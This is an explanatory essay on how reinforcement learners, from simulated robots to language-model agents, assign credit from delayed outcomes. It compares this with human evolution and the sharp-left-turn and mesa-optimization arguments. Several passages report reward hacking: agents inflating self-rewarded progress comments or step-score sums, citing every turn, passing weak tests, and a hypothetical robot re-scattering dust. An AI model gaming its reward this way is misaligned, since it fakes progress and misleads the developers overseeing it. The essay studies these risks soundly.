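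More experience does not always overcome a long horizon. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included moving a series of cubes, solving a puzzle by pressing buttons and walking through a giant maze. The robots were rewarded only for reaching the goal. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every one failed completely at the cubes. Making the network 35 times larger did not fix this. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects from recordings made in the same way, so the recordings were probably not the cause.

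Park and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to temporal-difference learning, which estimates each state's value from the value of the next state. Any error in that value is passed back too, and errors build up along the chain. They tested this with a simulated combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each, one right and one that sends the agent back to the start. One learner updated each state from the next state. Another updated from the state 64 steps further on, so in a lock of 4,096 states it had to pass value back through only 64 links. As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster, and its errors were larger in states further from the end.

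Shorter horizons also helped the robots. Updating values over several steps at once shortened the horizon, as did splitting the policy into one part that picks a nearby subgoal and another that works out how to reach it. Only a method that did both made real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all of them. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes something related for language-model agents, whose tasks may end in a single pass or fail. It argues that the number of steps an agent may take should depend on its competence instead of always being the maximum.

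A machine can credit every action with the final result, which is right on average but very noisy. Or it can pass value back one step at a time, which reduces the noise but lets errors accumulate. Learning remains difficult with either method when many steps separate an action from the outcome.

### Evolution strategies

Some programs learn from final scores without assigning credit to individual actions. In evolution strategies, a family of methods that imitates natural evolution, the program makes random changes to the whole policy and compares total scores. Salimans and colleagues used a simple version of this approach.

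1. Make n copies of the policy and add a different random change, σεᵢ, to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Let each copy play one complete episode and record only its total score, Fᵢ.
3. Move the original parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_nε_n).

Suppose a policy has one parameter, and two copies change it by +0.1 and −0.1, so σ is 0.1 and the values of ε are 1 and −1. If the copies score 12 and 8, the sum of each score times its ε is 12 − 8 = 4, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 20. The program therefore raises the parameter, using only the final scores and no information about what either copy did during its episode.

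In evolution strategies, the noise does not grow with episode length, because each copy gets its random changes once, before the episode starts. A policy-gradient learner makes a new random choice at every step, so a long episode contains thousands of random choices that could explain the score. In Pong, evolution-strategies agents learned about equally fast whether they chose an action every frame or every fourth frame.

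The method usually needs more experience, but it can collect that experience very quickly because the copies can run on separate computers that exchange little more than their scores. On most Atari games, Salimans and colleagues needed three to ten times as much data to match a leading reinforcement-learning method. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

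Evolution strategies can improve large language models, although researchers long assumed the method would not work at that scale, because a random change to billions of parameters seems unlikely to be useful. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The program scored only the complete response. With 30 copies per round, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 18 to 21 points for two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In most cases, evolution strategies also needed less than a fifth as many attempts to match them.

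These results are surprising enough to need confirmation on other tasks. A Countdown problem is much shorter than a game of Dota, and the models had already learned from vast amounts of text. Qiu and colleagues don't know why 30 copies are enough, but they suggest that only a small part of each change to a model's billions of parameters may matter for the task.

Evolution strategies are the closest to natural selection of the methods that learn from a final outcome. Both favour whole designs according to how they do over a complete life, and neither has to link the result to any particular action. But an evolution strategy combines all the copies into one new parent, whereas selection changes how common variants are in a population. Programmers also choose the score and can give every copy the same task. The copies don't learn during their episodes, so the method is more like selection for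 fixed responses than like Singh and colleagues' nested search, in which selection provides a reward and the individual learns from it.

### When no attempt succeeds

All of these methods can learn only if some attempts score higher than others. If an agent has to get 100 two-way choices right in a row before it scores anything, and it starts by choosing at random, its chance of success on each attempt is about 1 in 10³⁰. Averaging over more attempts won't help when nearly all of them score zero. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points come only after a long series of correct moves, the evolution-strategies agent scored zero, and the other methods compared with it scored almost nothing.

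Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel about a similar failure in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but they pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and received rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which have already learned a great deal from text. Karpathy loosely compares this training on text to evolution, because it gives the agent a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. He also doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for problem-solving, as opposed to motor skills such as throwing.

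The smallest model in the Countdown experiment had the same difficulty. It answered 0.1 per cent of problems correctly before training, and reinforcement learning raised this only to between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. Evolution strategies raised it to 14.4 per cent, perhaps because some of the altered copies could do things the original almost never did.

### At most one bit per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result therefore carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. If the chance of success is p, the average information is

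−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A single success-or-failure outcome provides 1 bit of information on average when the probability of success is 50 per cent, 0.47 bits when it is 10 per cent and 0.08 bits when it is 1 per cent. When success is unlikely, most outcomes are failures, and an expected failure provides little information.

A learner told only whether its answer was right can need far more attempts than one shown the right answer. Suppose it has to find a number between 1 and 1,000. If someone shows it the number, it needs one lesson. If it hears only "right" or "wrong" after each guess, it needs about 500 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports that 60 small training runs on a task of this kind fitted the expected pattern.

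Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to language models. The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. If this estimate is right, training should need to change only a small part of the model. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing the original parameters and training only a small add-on. The smallest version had about 3 million parameters, for a model of 8 billion. The add-on learned as well as a model in which every parameter could change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards for correct results, had 5.3 million attempts, and so at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes.

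*sft v rl* (2025) collects several objections from researchers who think that counting bits in this way understates what a model can learn from a result. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a success should change a model more when it was very unlikely. A one-in-a-million success does provide about 20 bits, compared with about 3 for a one-in-ten success, but such successes are rare, so the average over all attempts is still no more than one bit. Susan Zhang argues that the limit comes from giving a single pass-or-fail reward, and that reinforcement learning with rewards along the way can provide much more information.

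*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes first accepting the bit-counting argument and then being puzzled that reinforcement learning kept working so well. An attempt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and provide a single bit, whereas learning to predict text can provide several bits per token. Part of the explanation is probably that the model has already learned most of what it needs from text, so a few million bits are enough to make its existing good habits more common.

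The limit is much tighter for a mother. With 4.3 births and a 57 per cent chance that each child reaches 15, her children's survival gives her at most about 4.2 bits of information in a lifetime, and nearly all of that reflects luck. Suppose she knows that a way of feeding babies leads to either 57 or 62.7 per cent survival, and thinks the two equally likely. Each birth then gives her only about 0.0024 bits about which rate is correct, and all her births together give about a hundredth of a bit. Survival alone contains no more information than this, so a better method of learning would not help. She can do better only by using other information, such as how her babies look and behave.

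### Repeating, resetting and running in parallel

Machines can learn from a final outcome because their trainers can arrange the conditions that step 5 says a single life lacks.

| Difficulty | What trainers can do | A woman raising children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few outcomes | Repeat the task millions of times | About four births |
| Confounding | Restart from the same position and choose actions at random | Each child is born in different circumstances |
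| Delay | Run faster than real time, in many copies | About 21 years from choosing a mate to a first grandchild |

Repetition matters most, because averaging requires many results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts equal the lifetime births of about 1.2 million women who have 4.3 children each. A program can also learn from a lost game or the death of its simulated body, because its network keeps what it learned, whereas an animal learns nothing from a fatal mistake.

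Resetting makes the results comparable. In its mathematics experiments, Thinking Machines had the model try each problem many times and judged each attempt against the average for that problem. A correct answer to an easy problem earned little credit because most other attempts were also correct. This removes the effect of difficulty, just as the mother could remove the effect of good and lean years by comparing babies born in the same kind of year. But to do this as well as the program, she would have to raise the same baby 32 times from the same starting point.

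Running many copies at once shortens the wait. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on one-against-one Dota with 6,144 games running in parallel, for between 14 and 83 billion steps. They roughly estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as their method could after 5 billion steps, which is 100 to 1,000 times less experience. Some of this advantage comes from what people already know before they start. The gap still suggests that people learn Dota differently, partly by understanding why they lost, and that a learner using the machines' method would be even worse off with only one life.

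Repetition and parallel results can be partial, and birds such as thrashers and flycatchers have a little of both. Returning to the same starting conditions is harder, since even a second nest in the same summer comes later in the season than the first.

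## Language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, and reading the results. Each action and its result make up a turn. Trainers can run many attempts at a task in parallel, but each attempt may be long and often earns only one reward, at the end.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models up to the end of July 2026 and gives typical lengths for one attempt.

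| Task | Turns | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Household tasks in a text simulation, or shopping on a simulated website | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Navigating realistic websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

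These are rough ranges from a preprint by one independent researcher. The survey's audit of 42 of the papers is more reliable, because two researchers separately judged which difficulties each method addresses and agreed on 88.5 per cent of the judgements. It also found that 21 of the 42 papers gave no measure of uncertainty and only 10 included repeated training runs, so a gain of a few points in this field may be due to chance.

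### What the final outcome can still teach

Many of these agents learn through GRPO, a version of the policy-gradient rule. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the credit for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every action then gets a credit of 1.73 if its attempt succeeded and −0.58 if it failed.

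Training on the outcome alone works well for mathematics, even though DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on one competition. Zhang thinks this is because few of those tokens are real decisions. The method also works for agents on short tasks. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report results for a model with 7 billion parameters on two common tests. ALFWorld sets household tasks in a text simulation, and WebShop asks the agent to buy an item that fits a description. Before training, the model succeeded on 14.8 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 7.8 per cent of WebShop tasks. Training on the outcome alone raised these rates to 77.6 and 66.1 per cent.

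On longer tasks, one wrong action at turn 3 can make an attempt fail, and dozens of sensible later actions then get the same penalty. Zhang describes the RAGEN experiment, in which agents trained this way fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe action over and over. Zhang estimates in one passage of the survey that credit for each action is about 100 times noisier over 100 turns than over one, but says in another that no such rule holds in general. The second claim is safer, since the noise also depends on how the actions vary together.

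In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of 1,547 papers, which one person sorted mostly by rule. They find that a single final reward gives the learner less information as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps.

### When the record hides the sign of the credit

More data may not be enough to credit each step correctly. Zhang proves that when something outside the record affects both the agent's action and the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the record whether the action helped or harmed.

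In a hypothetical case, an agent has to upload a file, either whole or in pieces, to a server that is busy half the time and idle half the time. The agent checks the server's status with a tool whose output isn't logged. It sends the file in pieces when the server is busy and whole when it is idle. Every upload succeeds, and two different worlds would produce exactly this log.

| Server | Agent's choice | Result in the log | Other choice in world A | Other choice in world B |
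| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy | In pieces | Success | Whole: fails | Whole: succeeds |
| Idle | Whole | Success | In pieces: succeeds | In pieces: fails |

In world A, sending the file in pieces always works and sending it whole works half the time, so choosing pieces raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In world B, choosing pieces lowers it by 50 points. Someone with a million of these logs could not tell which world they came from. The mother who took her baby foraging was better placed to learn, because she could see what kind of year it was and sometimes made each choice in both kinds of year.

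A researcher who can save and restore the whole situation can find the answer.

1. Save the state just before the upload, including the server's state and the agent's own.
2. Let the agent carry on with the action it chose, and record the result.
3. Restore the saved state, substitute the other action, and let the same agent finish the task.
4. Do this for many saved states and average the differences.

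Restoring works because both actions start from the same hidden conditions, even if the researcher never learns what they were. Zhang proves that the average is correct in expectation if both runs share the same later behaviour, time limit and scoring. The average measures how much better one action is than a particular alternative, given how this agent behaves afterwards.

Restoring an earlier point in a task is often difficult in practice. Giving a model the same text again does not exactly recreate its internal state, and it does not restore a website that has since changed. Resetting a simulated computer can take seconds or minutes, and a message sent to real people cannot be taken back.

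Ordinary policy-gradient training mostly avoids the hidden-cause problem, because the agent's choices depend only on what it has read and on random sampling. The problem arises when someone assigns credit later from a log that omits part of what the agent read, or from records of how people or other agents behaved.

### Process rewards and hindsight

A process reward scores an intermediate step instead of the final result. In mathematics, one way to get such scores is to have the model continue several times from each point in a solution and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed when started just before a step and only two of eight succeed when started just after it, the step was probably a bad one.

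Each continuation of an agent's run would require restoring the environment. Developers often use substitutes, such as a learned value function or a second language model that sees the correct answer during training and judges each turn. Zhang regards these scores as stand-ins until someone checks them against runs from restored states.

Hindsight credit works backwards from the final result. Suppose an agent looks in the kitchen first in 20 per cent of all its attempts, but in 60 per cent of its successful ones. The ratio is 3, so by Bayes' rule, attempts that begin in the kitchen succeed three times as often as attempts in general. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, estimates such ratios with the agent's own language model.

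1. The agent makes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets the usual GRPO credit.
2. The program shows the model the successful final state and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took. This requires only one scoring pass, with no new attempts.
3. It divides each action's score by the average score for that attempt, and limits how large or small the ratio can be.
4. It multiplies the final reward, discounted for delay, by the ratio. It then compares the result with those of the other attempts at the same step, and adds this as extra credit. In successful attempts, it sets any negative extra credit to zero.

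If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. But the third step departs from the theory, which compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the result. An obvious action that the agent would have taken anyway has a true ratio near 1, but here it may score 0.9 and get extra credit, with a ratio of 1.5.

The method still did better than training on the outcome alone. The table also includes GiGPO, a competing method that compares what happened after the same observation in different attempts.

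| Test and model size | Untrained | Outcome only | HCAPO | GiGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.1% | 72.8% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 14.8% | 77.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 5.2% | 56.8% | 68.5% | 65.0% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 7.8% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 72.8% |

Tan and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers rather than rerunning them, though they kept the same settings. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is a point or less in three of the four rows, well within the variation between training runs. The lead is 3.5 points for the smaller model on WebShop, but a later version of the GiGPO paper gives 67.4 per cent there, which cuts it to about one point. That version also gives 75.2 per cent for the larger model on WebShop, higher than HCAPO's score. The gain over outcome-only training is more convincing.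 The agents also finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates credit from the agents' attempts at a task instead of relying on the model's judgement. If an action always has the same effect in a given state, the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. The method estimates these chances by combining all the attempts into one map of the states the agents visited. The credit for a step is the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose finding the right mug raises an agent's chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent, but the agent then wastes the rest of its time and fails. Finding the mug still earns a credit of log 3, or 1.10. HCAPO cannot give this credit when failures earn zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero.

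Zhu and colleagues report a gain of up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO on ALFWorld, and up to 4.7 points over the best method that assigns credit to individual steps. The approach needs a world in which the same states recur and actions have predictable effects, which is true of a household simulation but often not of a live website.

### Mixing credit for the attempt and the step

Credit for the whole attempt reflects the real result but does not distinguish between the actions in it. Credit for each step distinguishes between them but is noisy, because it may rest on only two or three comparable moments. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to combine the two kinds of credit.

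1. Each action gets an attempt credit, much as in GRPO.
2. It also gets a step credit in the manner of GiGPO, from comparing what happened after the same observation in a group of eight attempts.
3. The program measures how improbable the agent's response was, by the model's own reckoning, and divides this by the average for the attempt. The result, c, is 1 for a response of typical surprise and 2 for one twice as surprising.
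4. The weight on the step credit is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5c), up to a maximum of 1. The attempt credit gets the rest.

A typical action gets three-quarters of its credit from the step comparison, and a very surprising one gets all of it. The idea is that a surprising action often marks a point where the agent had a real choice.

A comparison on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested each part of the method.

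| Credit | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Attempt only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.05% |
| Weights assigned to steps at random | 88.54% |
| Weights that follow surprise | 96.88% |

The two kinds of credit performed similarly on their own, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The gain of about 11 points over attempt credit is the fairest measure, because both versions used the same training set-up. The published GRPO result for this model is 72.8 per cent, so roughly 13 points of the apparent gain over GRPO come from other differences. The 96.88 per cent figure is for a single trained model at its best point during training, and the last version of that model scored 96.09 per cent.

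### Letting the model choose which turns mattered

A long search task produces more text than the model can handle at once, so the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) derives credit from these summaries.

1. Whenever it writes a summary, the agent lists the earlier turns that contained the important evidence. It does this again at the end of the attempt.
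2. The program looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents.
3. In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets a bonus. The bonus is larger if at least two successful attempts cited a matching turn and no failed attempt did, and it disappears if a failed attempt also cited one.
4. In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failures cited a matching turn and no success did.
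5. The program multiplies the attempt's GRPO credit by the resulting weight for each turn. Turns without a citation keep their ordinary credit.

Suppose the attempt's credit is 1 and the bonuses multiply it by 1.5 or 2. A search that the agent cited in two successes and no failures gets 2, a search it also cited in a failed attempt gets 1, and any other cited search gets 1.5.

Yin and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions whose answers are scattered among many documents. Their method raised accuracy over the untrained models by 37.0 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36.2 points for one with 32 billion. It beat the best rival training method by 8.5 and 5.6 points, or about seven and five questions on a test of only 83. Plain GRPO, which trains on outcomes alone, was one of the rivals, so the gain over outcome-only training was at least that large.

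The method assumes that each turn contributes to the result independently. This is doubtful for searches, because one search often finds the name needed for the next.

### A reward that develops with the agent

The closest parallel to an evolved proximal reward is Self-Guide, described in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Before each action, the agent writes a short comment on whether it is making progress, then reads the comment when choosing what to do. The program also converts the comment into a reward of +0.1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative. It adds these rewards to the reward for the final result, and GRPO uses the total to train both the actions and the comments.

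An untrained agent's comments are poor guides to progress, so the researchers phase the rewards in.

- For the first 40 training steps, the comments guide the agent but earn nothing.
- From step 40 to 50, their weight in the reward rises from 0 to 1.
- From step 50 to 70, they count in full.
- From step 70 to 80, their weight returns to 0.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method raised success from 86.7 per cent with GRPO to 96.9 per cent on ALFWorld, and from 71.9 to 78.1 per cent on WebShop. Much of this gain remained when the comments guided the agent but earned no reward, with success at 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and 77.3 per cent on WebShop. Rewarding the comments therefore added 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 0.8 on WebShop.

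Singh's group used an outer search that scored rewards by fitness alone, while each agent pursued the reward it received. Self-Guide has no outer search. The same network acts, comments on its progress and receives the reward for those comments. In the middle of training, it can therefore get more reward by changing what it writes, whereas an animal can't make a bitter food rewarding by deciding that it tastes sweet.

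### Spreading the outcome or replacing it

These methods differ in whether an agent can earn credit for something other than success. Self-Credit only multiplies the outcome credit by a positive weight, so every turn gets positive credit if the attempt succeeded and negative credit if it failed. Citing a turn from a failed attempt more strongly therefore cannot make training reinforce it.

The raw credits of GraphHCA also spread the outcome over the steps. If a successful agent's chance of success goes from 20 to 60 to 100 per cent, its credits are 1.10 and 0.51, which add up to 1.61. Another successful agent that drops from 20 to 10 per cent, recovers to 50 and then succeeds gets credits of −0.69, 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to the same total. The second agent gets a negative credit for its detour without a lower total, while all failures share a lower total. This resembles the potential-based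 rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, though the later scaling of the credits removes any exact guarantee.

Self-Guide gives the agent a second goal by rewarding positive comments about its own progress. If success is worth 1 and each positive comment 0.1, an agent that fails after writing eleven positive comments would earn 1.1, more than the 1 earned by an agent that succeeds after writing only neutral comments. ALFWorld allows up to 50 steps, so an agent could earn up to 5 from its comments alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is not potential-based and would pull the agent away from the real task if it stayed, so they remove it at the end of training. They can do this because the agent still has the reward for the final result to learn from.

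In these experiments, success was higher with rewarded comments than with unrewarded ones in all nine combinations of model and test, so the rewards did not ruin training. But the rewards counted in full for only 20 training steps, which may be too few for an agent to learn to exploit them.

Other researchers warn of problems with longer use. A model rewarded with the sum of its step scores can raise the total by adding safe, easy steps that bring it no closer to the answer. Zhang describes a method called PURE that instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps as the reward. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, three more easy steps at 0.9 would raise the sum from 2.0 to 4.7 but leave the lowest at 0.2. Yin and colleagues warn that an agent could cite every turn, which would make its citations useless for assigning credit. They also point to earlier work in which training on a model's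 own feedback led to cheating and instability.

A model could also learn to satisfy a stand-in for the real goal without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues warn that the step scores used in training and the tests used afterwards may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress, in which case the agent would appear to improve even if it had not. The final outcome can also be a stand-in. They note that a substantial share of reported successes in fixing real software reflects weak tests or leaked answers instead of genuine repairs.

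### Episodes of weeks or months

Zhang reports that researchers have tested most of these methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, and lists agents that run experiments for several days as an open problem. An agent may save a note at turn 5 and need it at turn 25, which is already a longer gap than current methods typically cover. Zhang expects much longer tasks to need several levels of credit, for projects, stages and actions, whereas today's methods usually have two. This is a conjecture, as is the suggestion that, as tasks get longer, it becomes better to use computing power for finer credit than for more attempts.

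Chen and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can complete is usually measured by the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a week does not necessarily take an agent a week. The harder cases are tasks that have to wait for an outside event, such as a harvest, a clinical result or a customer's decision to renew a contract.

Running copies in parallel helps less with long tasks than with short ones, because each round of training has to wait for some attempts to finish. The adaptive-mixing agent trained for 300 rounds, each with 128 attempts at household tasks, which took about 31 hours at about six minutes a round. If every attempt lasted a week, 300 rounds would take nearly six years, even with all 128 attempts running at once. With month-long attempts, they would take 25 years.

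Trainers could shorten the wait by staggering attempts, or by training on short tasks and hoping that the skills carry over. They could also reward milestones, such as a working prototype or a satisfied customer after the first week. But they would need to know which milestones lead to success, and if each project takes months, they would have few finished projects to learn this from.

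## What the comparison does to the argument from human evolution

A developer who wants to train an agent on projects that last for months faces a problem like the one in human evolution, where reproductive outcomes come too slowly to guide a parent's learning. This similarity matters for a well-known argument about what AI systems will want. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things, such as good food, company and sex, and many use contraception. Training might likewise give an AI a goal that differs from the one its developers intended.

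Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in 2022. In a passage that Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Soares points out that apes couldn't reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry. Humans eventually could, but they went on eating for pleasure and invented condoms. He expects something similar when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields, an event he calls the sharp left turn. The AI's good behaviour in training may prove shallow and not extend to those fields.

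The argument starts from the observation that selection for reproductive fitness produced creatures that want other things, and it doesn't depend on why that happened. But the reason affects how far the lesson applies to AI. If people have proximal drives because one life is too short to learn from fitness, an AI that can learn from its objective might not need such drives.

### Two ways to match evolution with training

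One way to draw the comparison is to treat selection as the training run and a person, with all their inborn drives, as the trained network. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compare them like this. They consider a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and ask whether that goal will match the objective of the training. In symbols, training chooses the parameters

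θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

O_base is the training objective, O_mesa is the network's own goal, and π_θ is the behaviour that best serves that goal. Training scores the behaviour, not the goal. Singh and colleagues' nested search has the same form, with fitness as O_base and the inherited reward as O_mesa.

The other way is to treat a single lifetime as the training run. Byrnes prefers this version in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn about almost any subject, as people can.) He compares the human genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man. Learning during life corresponds to running the code, and an adult corresponds to the trained program. Natural selection corresponds to the engineers, or at most to an automatic search for a few settings,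 such as the number of layers.

Byrnes argues that developers are unlikely to use an automatic search to design a learning algorithm. Such searches work best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them directly. He therefore expects programmers to write the learning algorithm and add their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and obvious.

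Quintin Pope also objects to the analogy between selection and training. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) compares selection with learning during life and notes that what each generation learns is lost when it dies. *A lens on the sharp left turn* summarises his view that AI training is more like one continuous lifetime, because the network isn't repeatedly wiped. Pope was arguing about whether an AI's abilities would leap, but his point also matters for its goals. A person can learn little from a few births in a short life, and a network that keeps its parameters through millions of episodes doesn't have that limit.

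| In AI training | If selection is the training run | If a lifetime is the training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What training scores | Fitness | Inborn rewards, such as sweetness and pain |
| One episode | A whole life | A meal, a hunt or a quarrel |
| What carries over between episodes | Genes | Memories and habits |
| The trained agent | A person with inborn drives | An adult with learned habits and goals |

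The middle column treats selection as the training run, so a taste for sugar is part of the trained agent's goal. The delay, rarity and confounding of reproductive outcomes then have to explain why training produced an agent with goals of its own. The right-hand column treats a lifetime as the training run, so the same taste is part of the training signal, and those three features have to explain why the designer chose a reward that differed from the designer's purpose.

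### Stand-ins that save thinking

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason for stand-ins that is similar to the explanation from learning but doesn't depend on it. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out, before each action, how eating, cooperating or avoiding injury would affect their descendants. In an extreme example, a child would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later. People don't have to do this reasoning because selection made them care about food and pain directly.

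An invented example shows how much this saving could help. Suppose an agent considers plans whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and picks the one it judges best. In the time available, it can trace 10 plans to the final objective or judge 100 by a stand-in for that objective. The best of 10 plans has an average value of 0.91, and the best of 100 has an average value of 0.99. If the stand-in is useless in 5 per cent of situations, and the agent then picks a plan worth 0.5 on average, relying on the stand-in still gives an average of 0.97. The stand-in is the better choice here unless it fails in more than about one situation in six.

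Faster or more patient agents would have less to gain from stand-ins. In this example, an agent that could consider ten times as many plans with either objective would do better with the stand-in only if the stand-in failed in less than 2 per cent of situations. Conversely, Hubinger and colleagues warn that penalising a network for long computations could encourage stand-ins, even ones that led to worse results than the full objective would have.

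A stand-in can also fail suddenly when the agent gets new options. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that has learned to value sweeping dusty floors. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds that it can scatter the dust again, it will do so to sweep more.

If selection corresponds to the training run, it makes no difference that developers can apply their objective to every episode, because every human life also had some number of descendants for selection to act on. But people couldn't learn from selection, during their lives, which of their actions had helped. The trained agent is in the same position during an episode, when it has to work out for itself what will serve the objective.

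An AI may be much better than early humans were at understanding what it is being selected for. Hubinger and colleagues observe that early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed, or how their actions affected their fitness. To want fitness itself, people would have needed an inborn model of it that could fit into their genes. Machine learning seems different, because developers who want an agent to repair software can train a language model that has already read a great deal about software and what its users want. Similarly, in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal that fully understood its world would do best if it wanted only descendants.

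Hubinger and colleagues also argue that the parts of a network that deal with stand-ins may develop first, because training improves the network by small steps. Caring about the final objective is useful only once the network can predict how its actions affect the stand-ins and how the stand-ins affect the objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the network might then come to pursue the objective itself. Language models may partly reverse this order, because they learn how the world works from text before they are trained to carry out tasks.

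### A designer who could not reward fitness

Byrnes illustrates the lifetime version with a story about a minor goddess called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful way of learning and a set of rewards, including pain when they are injured and pleasure when they taste sugar. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave roughly as she hoped, and leaves. In 2025 she returns to find them taking hormonal contraceptives and drugs that suppress hunger, eating ice cream, and satisfying their urge to explore with video games.

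Byrnes writes that Ev could not make fitness an explicit goal, because nobody in her test groups knew what it was. According to the explanation from learning, rewarding fitness would also hardly have helped, because grandchildren come too late and too rarely for a person to learn much from the reward.

On this version, people learned from signals such as sweetness, not from fitness, and they still like sweet things. They are therefore not an example of a learner that got one reward and came to want something unrelated to it. Kaj Sotala reached a similar conclusion by a different route in a 2023 essay that Byrnes discusses. In Sotala's view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. For instance, dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones became common again when the air cleared. Selection similarly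 gave people many separate desires, including one to look after their children, and most people still have them. Sotala thinks an AI trained consistently towards one thing might keep to it at least as well as people have kept to those desires.

Byrnes grants that the old drives are still there but thinks Ev would still be astonished. People have used their knowledge to change their surroundings, and over time they have tended to invent things that trigger the old rewards more directly. He expects developers to get similar surprises from an AI that can invent new technology, even if they choose its rewards carefully. His warning applies regardless of why Ev's rewards were proximal, because almost any reward can stop serving its purpose when the learner gains options the designer never considered. Byrnes also says developers have an important advantage over Ev, who was away for the whole 100,000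 years, because they can test their systems and watch them at work.

### Whether developers need near rewards

The explanation from learning seems to weaken the analogy with human evolution most when training is compared to a lifetime, because developers can score every attempt by the result they want and repeat the training millions of times. If a reward teaches the wrong thing, they can see this and change it the same day, whereas selection could change an inborn reward only in later generations. If selection had to use stand-ins because reproductive outcomes come late and rarely, developers don't have to use them for a short task with a reliable test.

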